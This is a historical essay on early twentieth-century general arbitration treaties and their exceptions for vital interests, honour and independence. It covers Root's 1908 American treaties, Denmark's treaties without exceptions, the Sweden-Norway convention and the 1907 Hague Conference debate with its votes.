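Wehberg saw these treaties as part of a longer development that would end in a world treaty without reservations. His examples do not show steady movement towards one, since the widest treaties he quotes are from 1902 and 1905 and the narrowest from 1908 and 1909. Wilson likewise found that after 1907 the general tendency was against obligatory arbitration without reservations, though a few treaties went the other way. Governments already had a wider model than the Anglo-French treaty of 1903, because Spain had concluded its treaties with Latin American states before then. Most governments preferred the vaguer Anglo-French wording, even though an exception for constitutional principles at least refers to a text that an arbitrator can read.

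Wehberg suggested that future treaties could manage with only two exceptions, vital interests and national honour. This would have restored the exception that Denmark and Spain had found unnecessary and dropped one that they had kept. Cavalcanti (1914) replied to him in the same journal, in *Restrictive Clauses in International Arbitration Treaties*. As a Brazilian delegate at the Pan-American conference of 1906, Amaro Cavalcanti had proposed that no state should be allowed to go to war unless it had first offered arbitration and the other side had refused. A state that broke this rule would lose the right to demand complete neutrality from third countries. The plan did not need a definition of honour, because the penalty applied to any state that fought without offering arbitration, whatever the dispute was about. Brazil began signing treaties with the Anglo-French exceptions in 1909.

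### The American treaties of 1908

As secretary of state, Elihu Root made the formula standard for the United States. His predecessor, John Hay, had signed a similar group of treaties in the winter of 1904–05, but the Senate insisted on approving each special agreement as a separate treaty. President Theodore Roosevelt dropped the whole group rather than agree. Root's treaties met the Senate's demand by providing that the president would make special agreements "by and with the advice and consent of the Senate", which in practice meant a two-thirds vote for every case.

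Between February and May 1908 the Senate approved twelve of these treaties, with France, Switzerland, Mexico, Italy, Britain, Norway, Portugal, Spain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Japan and Denmark. Going by the dates in Myers's list, it approved each within eighteen days of signature, and the Spanish and Danish treaties took two days. The speed is understandable, because a senator who voted for a treaty could still vote against every arbitration under it.

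The twelve treaties copied the scope and exceptions of the Anglo-French agreement, lasted five years and named the Permanent Court as the tribunal. They differed mainly in how the other country would approve a special agreement. *Recent Arbitration Treaties Concluded by the United States*, the American editorial of 1908, quotes the variations. The treaties with France and the Netherlands referred to those countries' constitutional laws, and the Swiss treaty referred to the consent of the Federal Assembly. The kings of Sweden and Denmark could use whatever forms they found "requisite or appropriate". The Mexican treaty required the approval of Mexico's Senate as well as the American Senate, while the treaties with Italy, Norway and Portugal specified no procedure for the other country.

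Britain asked for two further provisions in its treaty with the United States, signed on 4 April 1908. The first reserved its right to obtain a self-governing dominion's consent before concluding a special agreement that affected that dominion's interests. The second provided that no special agreement would bind either country until the two governments had confirmed it by an exchange of notes. In a letter of the same day, James Bryce, the British ambassador in Washington, explained that the second provision was meant to give both governments the "freedom of action" that the American constitution already secured to the United States.

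The reservation for the dominions allowed a British government to cite the treaty if it refused a special agreement because Canada objected. Without the reservation, it would have had trouble reconciling such a refusal with its promise to arbitrate. The journal's editors considered the reservation superfluous because how Britain consulted Canada was Britain's own business, but that did not justify a refusal to arbitrate. Arbitrating a dispute about Canada now required the agreement of the British government, the Canadian government, the president and two-thirds of the Senate, and the British or American government could still withhold its confirming note.

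Germany had objected to this kind of arrangement at The Hague the year before. Its delegates argued that a general arbitration treaty would oblige the emperor to conclude the special agreement, and that his signature would bind Germany, while the United States would remain free until the Senate voted. The editors replied that an agreement could not bind one side without binding the other. They recommended saying plainly, as Britain and Japan had done, that it would take effect only when both sides had finally accepted it.

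This resolves only half of Germany's complaint. It prevents one country from being bound by a completed agreement that the other can still reject, but it does not address the earlier step, in which the emperor would have had a duty to reach an agreement and the senators would not. Britain removed that inequality by reserving the same freedom as the United States, which weakened its own promise to match the American one.

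Bryce's letter, with Root's concurrence, also excluded two sets of questions from the treaty on the day they signed it. The first was existing money claims, which Lord Salisbury had thought the safest kind of dispute to arbitrate in 1896. The second concerned a planned treaty on the waters along the Canadian border. The editors explained that a special commission would hear the claims and that experts would deal with the boundary, so the governments still intended to settle these disputes, whose details they already knew, by separate procedures.

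Unlike the others, the treaty with Mexico confirmed an article of the peace treaty that ended the Mexican–American War in 1848. Under that article, if one country proposed arbitration, the other had to accept unless it deemed arbitration "altogether incompatible with the nature of the difference" or with the circumstances. The old article covered political and commercial disputes of every sort and was in effect self-judging, because it expressly left the decision to the country that wanted to refuse. The new article covered only legal disputes and did not specify who would apply its exceptions. The drafters kept both, apparently without considering that they differed on who decides.

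By the end of 1909 Root and his successor had brought the number of American treaties to 26. Myers records exchanges of ratifications for 21 of them. Three years later, he could find American ratification but no exchange for the treaties with Argentina, Bolivia, Chile and Uruguay, and only a date of signature for the treaty with Greece.

The British treaty did lead to an arbitration, over American fishing rights off Newfoundland and Canada. Britain and the United States had argued about these rights for decades, and the editors thought the new treaty opened the way to a settlement. The two governments signed a special agreement on 27 January 1909 and confirmed it by an exchange of notes on 4 March, according to the American *List of Treaties and Conventions*. A tribunal at The Hague heard the case in 1910, so the additional approvals did not prevent arbitration when both governments wanted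 it. Britain later appealed to the same treaty over tolls on the Panama Canal, with less success.

### The journal's defence of the exceptions

In their editorial on Root's treaties, the editors of the *American Journal of International Law* also answered critics who thought that the exceptions left nothing worth having. They began with the difference between law and policy. A government could promise to send legal questions to judges, but none would give up control over political ones in advance. The exceptions, even the one for honour, which the editors found nearly meaningless, were there to keep legal disputes with a political side out of arbitration.

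The treaties already excluded political disputes by covering only differences "of a legal nature" and questions of treaty interpretation. If vital interests, independence and honour are political matters, the exceptions repeat that limit. They add something only where a dispute is legal and a government still does not want a legal decision. The editors acknowledged this possibility when they wrote that legal differences may be "very far-reaching" and sometimes involve a vital interest. The argument from the nature of judging therefore cannot justify the exceptions on its own. The remaining argument, that governments would not have signed without them, may well have been true.

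Governments could still arbitrate an excluded dispute by special agreement, as in the *Alabama* case, and the editors thought this a "conclusive" reply to the critics. But it did not answer the critics' complaint that the treaties imposed no duty to arbitrate such disputes.

Wehberg doubted the example too. He maintained that no state had ever arbitrated a dispute involving a real vital interest, and that neither the *Alabama* claims nor the Newfoundland fisheries dispute involved one. If he was right, the editors had shown only that governments will arbitrate serious disputes, which few people denied. His claim is hard to test, however, because once a government has agreed to arbitrate a question, anyone can say that the question cannot have been vital. The exceptions have the same problem, since the best evidence that an interest is vital is often that a government refuses to arbitrate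 it.

The American treaties raise a further problem for this reply, because the president had to negotiate a special agreement and obtain the Senate's consent before arbitrating any dispute, whether the treaty covered it or excluded it. The promise to arbitrate could therefore matter only as a reason that a president might give the Senate, or that a foreign government might give the president, for going ahead.

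That has some value, and it supports the editors' more modest argument that the treaties were good as far as they went. A government with no treaty can decline arbitration without explanation, but one that has signed is expected to say why the dispute is not legal or which of its vital interests is at stake, and some governments will be embarrassed enough to arbitrate instead. Myers, who wanted more arbitration, objected to the three phrases only for their "vagueness in application". He was harsher about leaving the parties to apply them. Where a treaty had exceptions, he wrote, the parties' "capricious opinion" decided whether a case could go to arbitration, and they had to form that opinion when the dispute was most acute.

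## Treaties with no exception, or with a court to decide it

On 12 February 1904, four months after the Anglo-French agreement, Denmark and the Netherlands signed a treaty with none of the three exceptions. They agreed to send every dispute between them to the Permanent Court of Arbitration if diplomacy failed to settle it. Other governments kept an exception but worded it more narrowly, and a few let arbitrators decide whether it applied. Diplomats who copied the Anglo-French wording therefore had other models, some of them older.

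### Denmark's treaties with the Netherlands, Italy and Portugal

The Danish–Dutch treaty had no fixed term, and its fourth article let any other state join. *Twee permanente tractaten van arbitrage* (van der Mandere, 1911) explains its one exclusion. If a Danish merchant had a claim against the Dutch state, and Dutch law allowed Dutch courts to hear it, the Netherlands had no duty to arbitrate. Critics feared that a country like Venezuela, whose law sent foreigners with claims against the state to its own courts, could use such a clause to refuse arbitration. But the exclusion was easier to check than one for honour, since anyone could read in a country's statutes what its courts could hear. Wilson found that even the widest treaties usually protected national courts in some way.

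In the Dutch lower house, some members complained that the treaty covered mere conflicts of interest as well as legal disputes. They thought it obvious that arbitrators should not decide questions of honour, independence or vital interests, and they disliked the idea that foreigners would often determine how the government acted in important matters. Van der Mandere answered that a tribunal settles an existing dispute and does not direct policy. That is only partly true, because a government has to change a tariff if a tribunal decides that a treaty forbids it.

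The foreign minister, Melvil van Lynden, argued that the critics were inconsistent. Anyone who believed that power settles disputes between states should oppose all promises to arbitrate in advance, even those with exceptions, while anyone who believed that law should settle them had no reason to want exceptions. Those who believed in law, he said, expected disputes over national existence to stop arising once states accepted international justice, and did not mean to stake the nation's existence on fallible judges. He also recognised a more cautious view, that governments had too little experience of obligatory arbitration and should first try it on some kinds of dispute. This view was easier to defend, because nobody in 1904 could test the prediction that grave disputes would disappear. The house had to accept or reject the treaty as it stood, and accepted it by a large majority.

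Denmark later signed similar treaties with Italy, in December 1905, and with Portugal. Article 1 of the Italian treaty, which Wehberg quotes in *Restrictive Clauses In International Arbitration Treaties*, covers "all differences of whatever nature", including those arising from events before the treaty. According to Wilson, the Portuguese treaty covered every dispute except claims that belonged in local courts. A government could still take those claims to arbitration if they depended on the application of a convention or if the local courts had denied justice. Wilson dates this treaty to 1906, but Myers dates its signature to 20 March 1907.

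According to Wilson, only the Italian treaty let one party bring a case alone. The Danish–Dutch treaty relied on the ordinary rules of the 1899 Hague Convention for the special agreement, so either government could stop a case by refusing to agree on the question for the arbitrators, as Britain or France could under the 1903 agreement. Neither the Danish nor the Dutch government could have claimed, however, that the treaty excused such a refusal on grounds of honour.

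The treaty took effect on 8 March 1906. Its entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *General Treaty on arbitration* (1904), gives no end date.

### How Italy and the Netherlands dealt with a government that refused to cooperate

The treaty that Italy and the Netherlands signed in Rome on 20 November 1909 also covered every dispute, including those with earlier causes. Unlike the Danish–Dutch treaty, it had a procedure for cases where a government would not sign a special agreement.

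If Italy wanted to arbitrate and the Dutch government refused to agree on the question, a commission of five would write the special agreement. The two governments were to form the commission under the Hague rules for choosing a tribunal. If the Dutch government also refused to help form the commission, Italy could ask the King of Sweden to appoint one or more arbitrators from the Permanent Court's list. He could not choose nationals of either country or anyone either country had put on the list. The arbitration could then go ahead without a special agreement. Van der Mandere observes that a government that obstructed the case would lose only its influence over the choice of arbitrators.

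Article 6 of the treaty did allow some delay. If a dispute belonged in a country's own courts, a party could refuse arbitration until the highest court had ruled, unless the courts denied justice. Van der Mandere disliked this because Italy could then ask an international tribunal to reconsider a final Dutch judgment. In the invented quarantine dispute, a treaty on these terms would have let France delay arbitration until its own courts had heard the British traders, but not block it permanently by disputing the wording of the question.

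The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that every reservation greatly reduced the value of an arbitration treaty, and that the Netherlands should sign limited treaties only in special cases. Yet Myers records that the Netherlands renewed its arbitration treaties with Britain on 16 December 1909 and with France on 29 December. Both were limited treaties that followed the Anglo-French pattern. The Dutch apparently preferred a limited treaty with a great power to no treaty at all.

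Wilson notes that Italy's treaties with Belgium, Norway and Sweden in 1910 and 1911 made the special agreement obligatory but kept exceptions for such matters as independence and territorial integrity. A government could therefore give up its power to block the special agreement without agreeing to arbitrate every dispute.

### The exception for constitutional principles

Several Spanish-speaking countries had adopted a narrower exception before 1903. The treaty that Spain and Uruguay signed in Mexico City on 28 January 1902 excepted only disputes that affected the fundamental principles of either country's constitution. Its second article also barred both governments from reopening questions they had already settled for good, although arbitrators could still rule on whether a settlement was valid, what it meant and how to carry it out.

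According to Wilson, the general arbitration treaty of 28 May 1902 between Argentina and Chile contained the constitutional exception and let either country begin a case by a simple demand. Van der Mandere lists the treaty among those with no exceptions, even for the constitution. Wilson is probably right, because he names the exception and adds that it often appeared in later Latin American treaties.

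Which disputes this exception kept out of arbitration would depend on the constitution. If a country's constitution reserved public office for citizens, a foreigner's claim to office under a treaty would raise a constitutional question, while an ordinary claim for damaged property would not. A constitution that described the national territory might bring a boundary dispute within the exception. A government could also amend its constitution after signing the treaty, but arbitrators would still have a text to read.

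Spain and Italy also limited each party's freedom to interpret the exception. Wilson reports that their treaties with Latin American states provided for arbitration on the nature of a dispute. If Uruguay said that a claim affected its constitution and Spain disagreed, arbitrators could settle that point before the claim itself was dealt with. The Anglo-French agreement had no such step, and Spain did not include one with every partner. The Swedish government explained in a bill to parliament (Kungl. Maj:t, 1928) that under Sweden's 1905 treaty with Spain, the parties themselves generally decided whether an exception applied.

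### The Central American Court of Justice

On 20 December 1907 Costa Rica, Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador agreed to create the Central American Court of Justice to decide every dispute between them that diplomacy could not settle, whatever its nature or origin. Wilson considers this perhaps the best example of obligatory jurisdiction without reservations in the period. The court had its own sitting judges, so one government could sue another without first negotiating a special agreement.

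In 1908, within a year of the treaty creating the Central American Court of Justice, Honduras and Nicaragua brought a case accusing Guatemala and El Salvador of helping a revolt in Honduras. Under a treaty like the Anglo-French one, the accused governments could easily have called this a matter of honour and refused to arbitrate. Instead they defended themselves before the court, which rejected the claim.

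In 1914 Nicaragua signed a treaty that gave the United States the right to build a canal through Nicaraguan territory and to have a naval base on the Gulf of Fonseca. Costa Rica and El Salvador sued, arguing that the treaty violated their own rights. Nicaragua objected that the dispute also concerned the United States, which was not a member of the court. The judges heard both cases anyway and ruled against Nicaragua in 1916 and 1917, but it refused to accept the judgments. The court closed in 1918, when its founding agreement expired after ten years.

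Nicaragua had no exceptions to rely on, so it could not keep the dispute from the judges. Its objection resembled the Anglo-French agreement's exception for the interests of third parties, which the Central American states had left out of their treaty. With that exception, the court would not have issued a judgment it could not enforce, but Costa Rica and El Salvador would not have had a hearing.

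### The convention between Sweden and Norway

Sweden and Norway had shared a king since 1814. On 7 June 1905 the Norwegian parliament declared the union dissolved. The Swedish parliament, the Riksdag (1905), replied in July that the union could not end without the consent of Sweden's king and parliament. Its conditions included a Norwegian election or referendum and a special zone along the southern part of the border. Influential Swedes wanted to keep Norway in the union by force, although King Oscar II opposed war.

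Delegates from Sweden and Norway met at Karlstad and reached a settlement in September. The Spectator's *The anticipations of a satisfactory settlement between Sweden and Norway* reports that they agreed to arbitrate disputes at The Hague unless these affected either country's independence, integrity or vital interests. They also agreed on a neutral zone on both sides of the southern border. Norway could keep its forts at Kongsvinger and some old works elsewhere, but had to demolish the other fortifications in the zone. An Associated Press summary, *Protocol is signed*, adds that the duty to arbitrate would last ten years, then renew for ten years at a time unless one side gave two years' notice. The governments signed the arbitration convention on 26 October 1905.

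The exceptions look much like those of 1903, with integrity in place of honour. The important difference was that arbitrators could decide whether they applied. Lindhagen (1914) explained in a motion to the Swedish parliament, *Motioner i Andra kammaren, Nr 240*, that Sweden's treaties with Norway, Denmark and Italy also sent to arbitration any disagreement over whether a dispute touched a country's vital interests. If Norway refused a case on that ground and Sweden objected, the arbitrators would first decide whether the case really involved Norway's vital interests. If they found that it did not, Norway would have to arbitrate the case.

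Lindhagen describes this power only for vital interests, so a government that wanted to keep the decision for itself had reason to invoke the exception for independence or integrity instead. The two governments would also have to form a tribunal to answer even the preliminary question. But a government that refused to help form one would be breaking a promise to let others decide. Under the Anglo-French agreement, a government could block a case in the same way and maintain that it was only using an exception.

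The arbitrators would still have had to decide what "vital interests" meant. Lindhagen, who supported unlimited arbitration, thought the lack of settled international law made governments afraid of arbitrary judgments. He was less worried about vital interests other than independence and integrity, because arbitrators would usually have agreements and earlier decisions to follow. His example was an unclear border, which involved a vital interest to some degree but did not threaten either country's existence.

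Sweden and Norway had such a border. In 1897 their commissioners agreed on the line through the coastal waters as far as a place they marked point XVIII. Both countries claimed the Grisbådarna, fishing grounds beyond that point. Fishermen on the Swedish island of Nordkoster said that only Swedes caught lobster there, while Norwegian witnesses contradicted one another. The map from a 1661 boundary treaty placed the islands so badly that a Swedish minister thought its line would cut across Norwegian land.

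The Swedish and Norwegian governments agreed on 14 March 1908 to arbitrate. Statsutskottet (1908), a committee of the Swedish parliament, printed the agreement, which does not mention the convention of 1905. The agreement set up a separate tribunal with one Swedish member, one Norwegian member and a president, whom the Queen of the Netherlands would choose if the parties could not. The arbitrators had to decide whether the 1661 treaty and map fixed the boundary and, if they did not, to draw one from the facts and the principles of international law. Fishermen from both countries could keep fishing as before until the end of the third calendar year after the award.

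The tribunal gave its decision on 23 October 1909 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Grisbådarna, Norway v. Sweden*, 1909), awarding the Grisbådarna to Sweden and a neighbouring bank, the Skjöttegrunde, to Norway. Neither government had claimed that its vital interests prevented arbitration, so the arbitrators did not have to rule on that question. The clause giving them the power to do so appears never to have been used before 1914. A Swedish minister had already proposed arbitration in March 1904, while the two countries still shared a king, so the case does not show that the 1905 convention brought the parties to arbitration.

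### Whether only states with little to fight about signed such treaties

Van der Mandere anticipated the objection that Denmark and the Netherlands had risked very little because they were small, had no common border and were unlikely to have a serious quarrel. He replied that they had invited every other state to join their treaty, and that this showed confidence in law even against the great powers.

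The debate in the Dutch parliament weakens this reply. Members said they could accept these terms with Denmark but not with every other country, and they most strongly criticised the article allowing others to join. Many also objected that this article would let the government bind the Netherlands to new partners without parliament's approval. The Italian treaty left the article out and met much less opposition, though this may be partly because its supporters could point to the earlier treaty as a precedent.

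No two great powers promised each other unlimited arbitration, which also supports the objection. Italy promised it to Denmark and the Netherlands, and van der Mandere mentions treaties without exceptions between France and both Ecuador and Korea. Lindhagen explained the great powers' caution differently. He thought a state that ruled over a conquered nation had a "bad conscience" and feared that someone might question its right to the territory. This could explain why an empire wanted an exception for territorial integrity, but it hardly explains why Britain and France wanted one for honour.

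Argentina and Chile do not fit the objection. They had a long dispute over their Andean border and had been buying warships against each other, yet they accepted a broad duty to arbitrate that either could enforce by starting a case. The Central American governments were not quiet neighbours either, since Honduras and Nicaragua had fought a war in 1907, the year they agreed to the court. Sweden and Norway kept three exceptions, but within months of a crisis that could have led to war, they agreed to let arbitrators decide whether one of those exceptions applied.

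But these rivals did not rely on a general arbitration treaty to settle their most dangerous quarrel. Argentina and Chile had already submitted their border dispute to a British arbitrator, and they agreed to limit their navies on the same day they signed the treaty. Sweden and Norway met at Karlstad to negotiate the end of their union and the removal of the forts. Having dealt with the disputes most likely to cause a war, the governments had less to fear from arbitrating later ones. A treaty partner therefore did not have to be distant, but it probably helped to have settled the main quarrel or to have a separate plan for settling it.

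Even then, Norway remained cautious. In 1913 a meeting of Scandinavian members of parliament in Stockholm urged their governments to make treaties covering all disputes if possible, especially when they renewed the treaties among themselves. The resolution passed unanimously, but eleven of the fifteen Norwegian delegates did not vote. Officially, they did not want to commit themselves while the Norwegian authorities were considering the matter. Lindhagen heard privately that they were reluctant to give up the exceptions for independence and integrity. He suspected they feared, however remotely, that Sweden might one day ask arbitrators to revive the union on the ground that Norway had broken it unlawfully.

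Lindhagen considered those two exceptions unnecessary. He argued that two people who promise to arbitrate their disputes do not put their lives or freedom at risk, and that a country's independence could likewise never be a proper subject of dispute. But in July 1905 the Swedish parliament had disputed Norway's independence by denying that it could leave the union on its own, so the Norwegians had more reason than most to want independence named in a treaty. Lindhagen's 1912 motion for wider treaties won no support in the Swedish lower house, and his proposal to state in the 1913 resolution that nobody could dispute the independence of the three kingdoms also failed. By 1927, however, Sweden had signed arbitration treaties without reservations with Norway, Denmark and Finland, as Kungl. Maj:t (1927) reported to parliament.

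## The 1907 Hague debate over whether the clause left any obligation

Denmark and the Netherlands had opened their treaty, which had none of the three exceptions, to every other state. But when 44 governments met at The Hague from June to October 1907, the American delegation proposed the Anglo-French wording of 1903 for a worldwide treaty. The German delegates answered that a treaty in those words would be obligatory only in name. Sir Edward Fry, the chief British delegate, admitted that a state could easily escape the obligation but still thought the treaty worth signing.

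Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences* covers the argument over four weeks in a committee of eighteen countries and seven sessions of the First Commission, where every government had a vote. *The Second Hague Peace Conference* (Hill, d'Estournelles de Constant and Scott, 1908) gives the accounts of three American and French delegates.

### A general rule with exceptions and a list without them

The American text covered legal disputes that diplomacy had failed to settle, above all those about the meaning of treaties. It excepted any dispute that affected the vital interests, independence or honour of either party, or the interests of other states. The Anglo-French agreement had read as if a dispute had to affect the honour of both countries before one of them could refuse arbitration, and the word "either" corrected this.

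The American proposal let each government decide for itself whether a dispute came under an exception, which the 1903 treaty between Britain and France had not settled. Under the 1903 wording, it could still be argued that a government had broken the treaty by honestly misjudging its own interests, and the American proposal ruled that argument out. The proposal's fourth article also required a special agreement for each dispute, and in the United States each agreement would need the Senate's approval.

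Portugal proposed a list of subjects instead. Its delegate, the Marquis de Soveral, said he had based the list on treaties signed since 1899 and on a model treaty the Interparliamentary Union had adopted in London in 1906. That model derived from the Russian draft of 1899. Britain, Sweden and Serbia added more subjects, and the committee voted on 24 of them. Governments would have to arbitrate disputes on the subjects in the final list, without any exception for honour, independence or vital interests.

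Six subjects won the most support, with twelve votes each in favour, four against and two abstentions. They were free help for destitute sick foreigners, the protection of workers, the prevention of collisions at sea, weights and measures, the measurement of ships, and the wages and estates of dead sailors. Only two others won a majority of the committee: copyright, and the amount of damages where a government already admitted it owed them. Patents and trade marks came last, with four votes in favour and nine against, and posts and telegraphs did little better. The committee of 1899 had unanimously approved all of these on first reading, but Germany then had the whole list struck out.

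The committee spent the most time on treaties of commerce and navigation but did not vote on them. Luis Drago of Argentina pointed out that a treaty on a single matter, such as import duties, could be legal and political at once. Marschall von Bieberstein, the chief German delegate, added that a question that was legal in theory could become political once governments quarrelled over it. A subcommittee divided commercial treaties into seven kinds, but the delegates could raise the same objection to each. This was a serious difficulty for any list without exceptions, because a government had to be confident that a subject would stay minor even in a dispute nobody had yet imagined.

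Supporters of the two plans combined them in one draft, with a general rule that let governments refuse arbitration over vital interests or honour, and a list of subjects on which they could not refuse. Treaties on collisions were on the list. If a French trawler and a Portuguese steamer had collided and the two governments disagreed about what such a treaty required, neither could have refused arbitration on the ground of honour. Treaties on fishing limits were not on the list, so in a dispute over one of those, either government could have declared the fishing grounds a vital interest, and the other could not have appealed.

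### Germany's objections

Johannes Kriege, another German delegate, told the committee that Germany would vote against every plan for obligatory arbitration by world treaty. He gave four reasons:

- The exceptions reduced obligatory arbitration to a name.
- Real arbitration was even less likely if a body such as the American Senate had to approve each case.
- The drafters' many precautions showed how little confidence they had in their own proposal.
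- A world treaty would get in the way of governments that were ready to promise more to particular partners.

In the commission, Marschall said of the project, "It calls itself obligatory, and is not so." He also predicted that governments would find it harder to agree on the treaty's wording than on their original disputes, and that arguing about the wording could make those disputes more bitter. The exception for honour gives his prediction some support. A government that wanted to avoid arbitrating a customs claim would have to announce that the claim touched its honour or independence, which is more alarming than a plain refusal.

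Kriege's first point was hard to fault as a reading of the general rule. A government could decide that an exception applied, and even without claiming one, it could refuse to agree on the question for the arbitrators. His last point was weaker, because the proposal did not stop two governments from promising each other more, as Denmark and Italy had done in 1905.

The exceptions did not apply to the list, however, and Germany voted against all 24 subjects on it, including the measurement of ships. So did Austria-Hungary, although its delegate, Kajetan von Mérey, said he supported true obligatory arbitration, meaning arbitration without exceptions. If the exceptions had been the main objection, the two governments could at least have accepted the subjects that raised no political question.

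Marschall had a different complaint about the list. He told the French newspaper Le Petit Parisien that it was neither serious nor rational, because it covered only matters of secondary importance, according to the Dominion's *Germany and Peace* (1907). In Britain, the Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) called the subjects "extremely unimportant" and Marschall's speech the most effective of the debate. Together, the German objections were that governments could escape the duty in important disputes and would be firmly bound only in minor ones.

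This was a fair description of the draft, but the list could still have some value, and Drago made the best case for it. He compared the subjects to the first shoots of a sapling, which look like very little but are all the tree has. He argued that even an incomplete draft would prepare the way for those who came later and save them time, and that they would probably meet different difficulties from the ones delegates were now imagining. Unlike the Russian case for a list in 1899, his argument did not depend on the claim that small disputes damaged relations between states.

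Several governments that voted with Germany held the opposite view of the exceptions. According to Hull, the Belgian, Swiss, Greek and Turkish delegates opposed the draft chiefly because they would not give up the exceptions for any subject. No redrafting could have satisfied both these delegates, who objected to the list because it lacked exceptions, and Germany's, who objected to the exceptions in the general rule.

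Marschall also raised practical problems. He asked whether an award between two states would bind the treaty's other signatories as a precedent, how a government could carry out an award if its parliament refused to pass the necessary laws, and how to separate cases for arbitrators from cases for national courts. Supporters of the draft replied that governments faced such problems under separate treaties too. That was a good answer on parliaments and courts but a weaker one on precedent, because a tribunal that interprets a forty-state treaty in a dispute between two members also interprets it for the other thirty-eight.

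### The clause that Germany had already signed

Fry answered Marschall's criticism by congratulating him, in effect, on proving that Germany's own treaty with Britain was useless. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Germany* (1904) supports the comparison, since it has the same exceptions and also requires a special agreement in each case. Unlike the American proposal, it does not expressly let each government judge whether an exception applies, but it names nobody else to decide.

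Marschall could hardly disown the agreement. In the same speech he said that Germany had hesitated in 1899 but had since concluded both general and subject-specific treaties of obligatory arbitration, and would conclude more. Yet if the words created an obligation between Germany and Britain, they would still create one when other governments signed them. Joseph Choate, the chief American delegate, told the commission that Germany seemed to have two first delegates with different voices, one of whom adored obligatory arbitration in the sky but turned to the wall when it came near.

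Marschall defended Germany's policy in the newspaper interview by explaining that it wanted to choose its partners, starting with countries that shared some of its interests, rather than make agreements with every country. This makes sense for a clause that each side applies for itself, because the value of such a promise depends largely on the honesty of the government that gives it. Germany might trust Britain not to call a trivial claim a matter of honour without extending that trust to all of the 42 other governments at The Hague.

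But that objection concerns the partners, whereas Marschall had told the commission that the wording was defective. The exceptions also protected Germany from partners it distrusted. If one of them demanded arbitration of an awkward claim, Germany could decide that the claim touched its vital interests. If the general rule was as empty as the German delegates maintained, Germany would have lost little under it. Its real risk was that it might keep its promise while others did not, so the promise was not quite empty.

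### Whether a weak promise was still worth making

Fry admitted that the treaty's obligatory character was not very pronounced and that a state could break the *vinculum juris*, the legal bond, without difficulty. But he said that law was not the only thing that governed nations, and that the treaty would still have "a very great moral value" as an expression of the conscience of the civilised world. He argued that a law depends on the moral ideal behind it, and that the ideal gains from being put into legal terms.

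The last part of this argument is the most useful, because a government's own ministers and newspapers can quote a written promise back to it. But the exceptions also give the government a legal excuse. If it pleads its honour, its critics must accuse it of lying, which is much harder than pointing to a broken promise.

Fry was also relying on a public that cared about The Hague. So was Choate, who told the commission that every power would have to bow to public opinion. But in his 1913 lectures, *The Two Hague Conferences*, Choate recalled that The Times had dismissed the conference as "a sham". He blamed domestic party politics for the British press's hostility. He may have been right, but Fry's argument needed newspapers that would make trouble for a government that refused to arbitrate.

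Elsewhere the delegates did more to discourage refusal. They agreed that a government in a dispute could send the bureau at The Hague a note offering arbitration, which the bureau would pass to the other side at once. D'Estournelles thought this would force the second government to accept or decline publicly. They also adopted a convention under which governments gave up the use of force to collect contract debts owed to their citizens. A creditor state could still use force if the debtor refused arbitration, prevented a special agreement or ignored the award, and the convention made no exception for the debtor's honour. The draft for a world treaty of obligatory arbitration contained no comparable penalty for refusing arbitration or blocking the special agreement.

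Supporters of the American proposal also argued that most separate treaties already contained the exceptions and had not prevented all arbitration, so a general treaty with the same exceptions would not do so either. Very little evidence was available in 1907. Scott counted four cases that the Permanent Court of Arbitration had decided since 1899. Three had gone there under agreements made before October 1903, so only one, the Muscat case between Britain and France, came from a general treaty with the three exceptions.

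Kriege was asking what the clause would require of an unwilling government, and even many more cases like the Muscat case would not have answered him. Neither government in that case had raised an exception that might well have applied, which shows only that the clause does not obstruct willing governments. To answer Kriege, a supporter needed a case in which a government had wanted to refuse arbitration but had accepted it because of its treaty. No one cites such a case in the speeches that Hull reports.

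The delegates of China, Persia and Siam did think the wording mattered. The draft would have exempted disputes about extraterritorial rights, the privileges that kept many foreigners in those countries outside local courts. The three delegations said they would not sign a treaty containing this exemption. The United States, Germany and Russia then moved to strike it out as offensive and unnecessary, and the commission agreed by 36 votes to two, with Britain and France opposed and five abstentions. The incident is weak evidence that the treaty would have bound anyone, since the exemption was insulting whether or not it had any effect. The exemption was also probably unnecessary, because a European government could have called its privileges a vital interest anyway.

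### The votes

The commission voted on the parts of the draft separately and then on the whole. The figures for the parts come from Hull, and the figure for the whole from Hill and Scott.

| Question | Committee | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| General rule for legal disputes, with the exceptions | 14 to 4 | 35 to 9 |
| Some list of subjects without exceptions | 13 to 5 | 33 to 11 |
| The proposed list without exceptions | 13 to 6 | 31 to 13 |
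| The whole draft | — | 32 to 9, with 3 abstentions |

One of these figures must be wrong, because 13 and 6 add up to 19 votes in a committee of 18. Hull's three totals for the commission also need some care, because each adds up to 44 even though he writes that Japan, Luxembourg and Montenegro always abstained. He seems to have counted abstentions as votes against, as he did for the committee's first vote, which he elsewhere gives as 14 to 2 with two abstentions.

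If so, at most six governments voted against the general rule. The number was probably five, because Hull names five that always voted no: Germany, Austria-Hungary, Greece, Romania and Turkey. Five also fits Choate's remark, quoted by d'Estournelles, that he could count his opponents on one hand. The Spectator reported a vote of 30 to six for the list after a debate on 5 October, with four abstentions and four absentees. That count matches none of Hull's totals and may be from a different vote.

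The count for the whole draft lists abstentions separately from votes against, which had risen to nine. The nine included Belgium, Bulgaria and Switzerland, which Hull describes as usually opposed, and Montenegro, which had abstained on the separate parts. The general rule was therefore more popular on its own than together with a list that had no exceptions. This gives some support to the claim that governments would not sign without the exceptions, though the difference was only a few votes and most governments had been willing to accept both.

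Not every vote reflected a government's opinion of the text. Hill thought that some powers had voted against the draft mainly to keep others from being isolated. According to Choate, the Russian delegates also represented Montenegro. Yet Montenegro voted against the whole draft, while the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens argued for it.

### Why the majority failed

The conference needed practical unanimity to adopt a convention, so 32 votes were not enough. When Choate objected that a small minority was stopping a large majority from doing its duty, Mérey replied that a diplomatic conference was not a parliament and had no majority or minority. Marschall and Alexander Nelidov, the Russian president of the conference, agreed. They said that important measures required unanimity and lesser ones something close to it, and that abandoning this rule would endanger all future conferences.

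The British and American governments were in a poor position to complain, because their delegates had defended the same rule in 1899. Root had also instructed Choate that the aim of the conference was "agreement, and not compulsion". He wrote that if reasonable discussion failed, it was better to put a subject aside than to press it until it caused irritation.

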